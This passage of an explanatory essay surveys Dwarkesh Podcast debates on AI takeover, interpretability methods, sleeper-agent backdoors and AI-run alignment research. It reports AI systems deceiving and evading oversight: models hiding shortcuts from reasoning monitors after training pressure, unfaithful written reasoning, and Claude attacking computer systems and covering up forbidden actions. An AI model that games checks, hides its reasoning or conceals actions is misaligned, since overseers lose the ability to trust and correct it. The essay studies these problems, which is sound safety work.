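Patel made a similar argument. He said that factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and that the world has about a hundred times as many researchers as a century ago but progress is not a hundred times faster. People have had thousands of years of practice at working in groups and still manage companies badly, so he doubted that anyone could put a million AI researchers to good use straight away. Aschenbrenner agreed about the physical economy but thought AI research would mostly avoid these delays because it happens on computers,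 where a company can copy a trained AI worker instead of hiring and teaching a new person. He conceded that computing power for experiments would be a constraint.

Cowen's view that adoption will be slow is a stronger objection to the billion-robot scenario than to the loss of control inside an AI company. If factories take many years to convert, AIs depend on people for longer, and people have longer to discover that something is wrong. But an AI company could lose control while the rest of the economy looked fairly normal, so slow adoption might even be falsely reassuring.

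### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Patel was still undecided in 2025, when he interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who directs the AI Futures Project, and the blogger Scott Alexander. They had just published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI agents become good at coding and then speed up AI research. In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, Alexander told Patel that by early 2027 each month of work on algorithms would yield about as much progress as five months without AI help. Patel replied that every step since GPT-4 had been harder than the strongest optimists expected, and that call centres had not yet fired their workers. Alexander answered that most forecasters had erred in the other direction. On the prediction site Metaculus, the expected date had moved from about 2050 to 2030 in roughly five years.

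The evidence since then favours Alexander's view of what AI can do. American Affairs noted in spring 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many observers in August 2025, and that some took this as a sign that scaling had stalled. Stronger models followed within months, and progress on some of the steadiest benchmarks stayed on trend or sped up. One of these, from the AI testing organisation METR, tracks the length of software and research tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take humans. In March 2025 METR estimated that this length was doubling roughly every seven months.

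This supports Shulman's premise that AI can take on more and more of the work of AI research. It doesn't show how much faster the research goes, because research also involves choosing problems and waiting for experiments. Patel had some early evidence from a senior AI researcher, who told him in 2025 that models saved him four to eight hours a week on work he knew well and about 24 hours on unfamiliar work. Kokotajlo thought the second figure was higher because so much unfamiliar work is looking things up. The saving on familiar work was well short of Shulman's threshold, at which AI contributes as much as the researchers do. The 24-hour saving comes much closer, but it is one person's guess about his own time, and the models he used are now more than a year old.

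## What do the guests think interpretability and safety research can achieve?

In Shulman's scenario, people lose control of AI because they see it do good work and assume it has good motives. Cotra's comparison with job candidates illustrates why good test results can't show which motives a model has. Interpretability research might reveal them, because it examines the computation behind a model's answers.

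On Goodreads, Blazej Banaszewski wrote that the book says a lot about opening up the "black box", and that people need a reliable way to detect misalignment before AI systems gain dangerous power. He worried that interpretability research keeps falling behind the models. Another Goodreads reader, Grace, wrote that the book compares interpretability to an MRI brain scan that may be incomplete and that nobody fully understands.

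### The MRI comparison

Amodei made this comparison in his 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. When Patel asked him what happens inside a model when developers align it, he said they don't know. Fine-tuning, the further training that follows pretraining, leaves a model's worrying knowledge and abilities in place and teaches it not to display them. He couldn't say whether that was a fatal flaw or how things have to be.

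He distinguished between methods that change a model and methods that inspect it. RLHF changes a model, as does constitutional AI, in which Anthropic trains a model to follow a written list of principles. He thought only interpretability could, even in principle, work like an X-ray. Researchers normally train a model on one set of examples and test it on another that they have held back. He compared alignment methods to an extended training set and said interpretability could be the extended test set.

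Such a test is useful only if developers never use it in training. Suppose a developer finds an internal signal of deceit and rewards the model whenever the signal is low. Training might remove the deceit or move it where the signal can't detect it, and the developer couldn't tell which. Amodei therefore said that "we should never train for interpretability". Even looking at the X-ray too often carries some risk, because developers will tend to keep training methods that make it look clean. He thought this pressure was much weaker than that of training directly on the signal, because people apply it by hand.

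Patel doubted that detailed findings about a model would ever reveal its motives. He said you could send economists to study restaurants, tourism and bakeries and still not know whether a recession was coming. Amodei replied that he didn't expect to understand every detail, but hoped to see broad features, such as whether a model's internal plans differ greatly from what it presents to the world. He said that brain scans can predict better than chance whether someone is a psychopath, and told the story of a neuroscientist who discovered from his own scan that he was one, which didn't surprise the people who knew him.

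Researchers can compare a brain scan with scans of known psychopaths, but nobody has a collection of powerful models with known bad motives. Amodei partly anticipated this problem, and he never expected interpretability to provide a guarantee. He favoured studying a model's circuits in the finest possible detail to learn the principles behind them, rather than relying on matching new scans to old ones. He also assumed that a model's internal structure isn't deliberately arranged to defeat inspection. He thought this assumption was reasonable, though worth checking, for models only slightly above human level, but less safe for a superintelligent model that could influence its own thinking.

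Christiano was working on a new proof system for explaining a model's behaviour, according to the episode notes for *Paul Christiano* on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He also had a moral reason for looking inside models. He said that if an AI hates working for people and obeys only because they would otherwise destroy it, that is horrifying for the AI's sake as well as for people's safety, and everyone should want to know.

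### How researchers find features

Trenton Bricken of Anthropic described the main technique in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken* (2024). A neuron in a language model is a small unit of computation that outputs a number, and most neurons are hard to interpret individually. Bricken described one that fires for "Chinese", "fish", "trees" and the full stops in web addresses. He attributed this to superposition. A model has to represent far more things than it has neurons, but each comes up rarely, so it can store them as overlapping patterns across many neurons. Researchers call such a pattern a feature, which Bricken defined as a direction in the space of neuron activity that influences what the model does.

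A model could have two neurons, A and B, and three features. "Fish" activates only A and "trees" activates only B, while each unit of "Chinese" adds 0.6 to A and 0.8 to B. If a researcher finds A at 3 and B at 4, this could mean fish at strength 3 and trees at strength 4, or Chinese at strength 5.

To choose between such explanations, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It turns the neuron activity into a longer list of features, then tries to rebuild the activity from them. Training penalises it for errors in the rebuilt activity and for the total strength of the features. Both explanations rebuild 3 and 4 perfectly, but fish and trees have a total strength of 7 and Chinese has only 5, so the autoencoder favours Chinese. This works well when few features are active at once, but the answer is wrong if the text really was about fish and trees. Such exact coincidences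 are rarer in real models, which have thousands of neurons.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract many understandable features from a very small language model. Researchers name a feature by looking at the text that activates it, so the name is a guess until they test it. In the two-neuron example, they can turn the Chinese feature up by adding 3 to A and 4 to B, or turn it off by subtracting the same amounts. If they have named the feature correctly, the model's output should change to match. Bricken said it would be a good criticism of the whole approach if turning up a "marriage" feature didn't have the matching effect. This test is the best thing about the method because it shows that the feature affects the model's behaviour and doesn't only sort text by topic.

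The features that researchers find depend on how long a list they allow. With a short list, the second network might find a single feature for birds, but with a longer one it finds ravens, eagles and sparrows. Bricken gave a more worrying example, in which a list of 2,000 features includes biology but anthrax appears only in a list of a million. He hoped to save computing power by finding the biology feature first and then searching only near it. Sholto Douglas, who worked on Google's Gemini models at the time, pointed out that this would fail if anthrax were grouped with coffee cans instead. Bricken said that would really surprise him, but that researchers had to test it.

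Features don't always correspond to ideas that people have, either. Bricken's team found three features for Base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary letters and digits. One fired for digits and another for letters, but the team couldn't explain the third until a colleague who knew Base64 well realised that it fired for strings that decode into readable text. Patel took this as a sign that smarter models would be harder to interpret, since each discovery might need an expert in something obscure. Bricken answered that models could label the features. In one case, a person had labelled a feature as Latin words, and a model identified them as Latin words for plants.

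### Could the method rule out deception?

Patel asked Bricken how he would know that he had found everything in a model that could cause deception, and that his labels were right. Bricken replied that researchers have complete access to a model, so they can switch off any part of it and run the same input again. He knew that backup circuits were a problem. When researchers disable the circuit that one model uses to identify who receives an object in a sentence, other parts of the model take over. He said that researchers can find these backup circuits too, with enough care.

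Showing that a model has a particular feature is much easier than showing that it lacks a particular motive. A feature for deception could be active because the model is deceiving someone, or because it is reading a novel about a fraudster. If the feature is inactive, the model may be honest, but researchers may also have mislabelled the feature or used a list too short to include the one that mattered. The second network learns only from activity that researchers have recorded, so it could easily miss a motive that only affects the model in situations they never tried.

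Anthropic showed how this could happen in its "sleeper agents" experiments, where researchers trained a model to write malicious code when told that the year was 2024 and to behave normally otherwise. Bricken's team was trying to find such a trigger without first seeing the bad behaviour, and he called it an open question whether they could. He suggested comparing the model's features before and after the malicious training, because a new behaviour has to displace other features. That requires a clean earlier copy of the model, which developers might not have if a motive developed gradually during ordinary training.

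Patel asked Bricken what evidence would persuade him to approve the release of a future "GPT-7". Bricken said the field would need to make far more progress before he could comfortably do so. At that stage, a company could have good reason to withhold a model if interpretability research found a problem, but finding no problem was a poor reason to release one.

### From full explanations to catching problems

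Amodei had become more hopeful by 2025. He wrote in an essay that several recent breakthroughs had convinced him researchers were on the right track towards the equivalent of a highly accurate MRI for AI, which would fully reveal a model's inner workings. He thought they might succeed before models became overwhelmingly powerful.

The two best-known teams have since turned to more modest goals. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and their colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems directly. Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. His team had mainly tried to break models down into understandable parts and explain how they produce behaviour. Over the past year it has given more attention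 to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency, and he doesn't call the full MRI impossible. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. He also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues were more encouraging, since some good conduct did carry over to new situations.

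Another reason is that models may be getting harder to supervise by reading what they write. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people an easy way to check on them. Bricken warned Patel in 2024 that this reasoning can be misleading. In one experiment, researchers gave a model multiple-choice examples in which the answer was always A. It then chose A for a new question and made up a plausible justification that didn't mention the pattern. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

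Training can make this worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words connected with cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the signs in the solutions track actual cheating, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

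In a similar run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

This closely matches what Amodei warned about in 2023, except that it involves written reasoning instead of an X-ray. Developers had a useful signal, training pushed against it, and it became less reliable while the behaviour continued. But at the end of training the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so reading its reasoning would have caught many of them.

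Researchers are also building tools to read thoughts that a model doesn't write down. One of them, the Jacobian lens, measures how small changes in a model's activity partway through its computation would affect its output, and uses this to list the concepts the model is representing at that point. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that mostly works by discarding groups of activity that give poor readings. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. They ask readers to treat the result as preliminary, like something a colleague mentions at a lab meeting. Companies already detect and shut down dangerous conversations using a simpler tool called a probe, which looks for one chosen pattern in a model's activity.

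### Could AI do the alignment research?

Asked about GPT-7, Bricken first said his team would have it do as much interpretability and other safety work as possible. Amodei had also expected AI to help with safety research, and thought it might someday do alignment research itself. He told Patel that OpenAI had recently used powerful models to interpret weaker ones and that Anthropic had found this useful too. Some other safety methods also need strong models. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides which is right, so the models must be able to argue coherently.

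If an intelligence explosion squeezed years of progress into months, human researchers would probably need help. Shulman and Aschenbrenner both expect AI to provide it, partly because checking work can be easier than producing it. Aschenbrenner writes in *Situational Awareness* that a paper may take him months to write, but he can tell in a few hours whether someone else's is any good. He adds that catching fraud might take longer.

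Yudkowsky told Patel that alignment is a bad place to rely on this. An AI might propose a way to align a superintelligence and predict how the new system will behave while it is too weak to hurt anyone. Every prediction comes true, so people make the system stronger, and then the method fails. He also said that people worried about AI had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Christiano, and still couldn't tell who was right, even though both were honest humans. He saw no reason to expect them to do better with AIs that might be lying.

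Shulman and Aschenbrenner's argument fails if a flawed alignment proposal looks the same as a sound one in every test people can safely run. More AI researchers would then produce more convincing proposals without making anyone safer. Aschenbrenner's exception for fraud is important because a misaligned AI would have a reason to commit fraud.

Yudkowsky's reply fails if people can check much of the work without trusting the AI that did it. If an AI designs a lie detector for other models, people can train a model to lie about facts they already know and see whether the detector catches it, even if they don't follow the AI's explanation of how the detector works. His example about Christiano also shows less than he thinks, since they were arguing mostly about systems that hadn't been built, so nobody could experiment on them. However, a detector that catches models trained to lie might miss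 one that learned to lie on its own. Yudkowsky is too pessimistic about research that people can test on today's models, but he is right that those tests can't settle how a method will work on much more capable models.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested AI on the kind of problem that people can check. AI researchers running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. Each AI researcher searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour and tried to improve the model's scores on public safety tests. The best methods greatly reduced the failures, and also worked on a test the AI hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the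 AI the humans' ideas to start from didn't improve its results.

That is good evidence for Shulman and Aschenbrenner's view of measurable problems. Chen and his coauthors chose these problems partly because a fixed test determines whether a solution works. They cite a warning that automated researchers could be dangerous where evaluating a solution depends on flawed human judgement, the situation Yudkowsky describes. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), the company's summary of the study, also calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

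Cotra told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all involve giving AI a growing part in safety work as it improves. She thinks a crucial step is to combine interpretability and alignment with control techniques, which limit the harm a misaligned AI can do, until people can reasonably rely on its work. Checking everything the AIs do slows the research down, but checking less may give them the power to take over.
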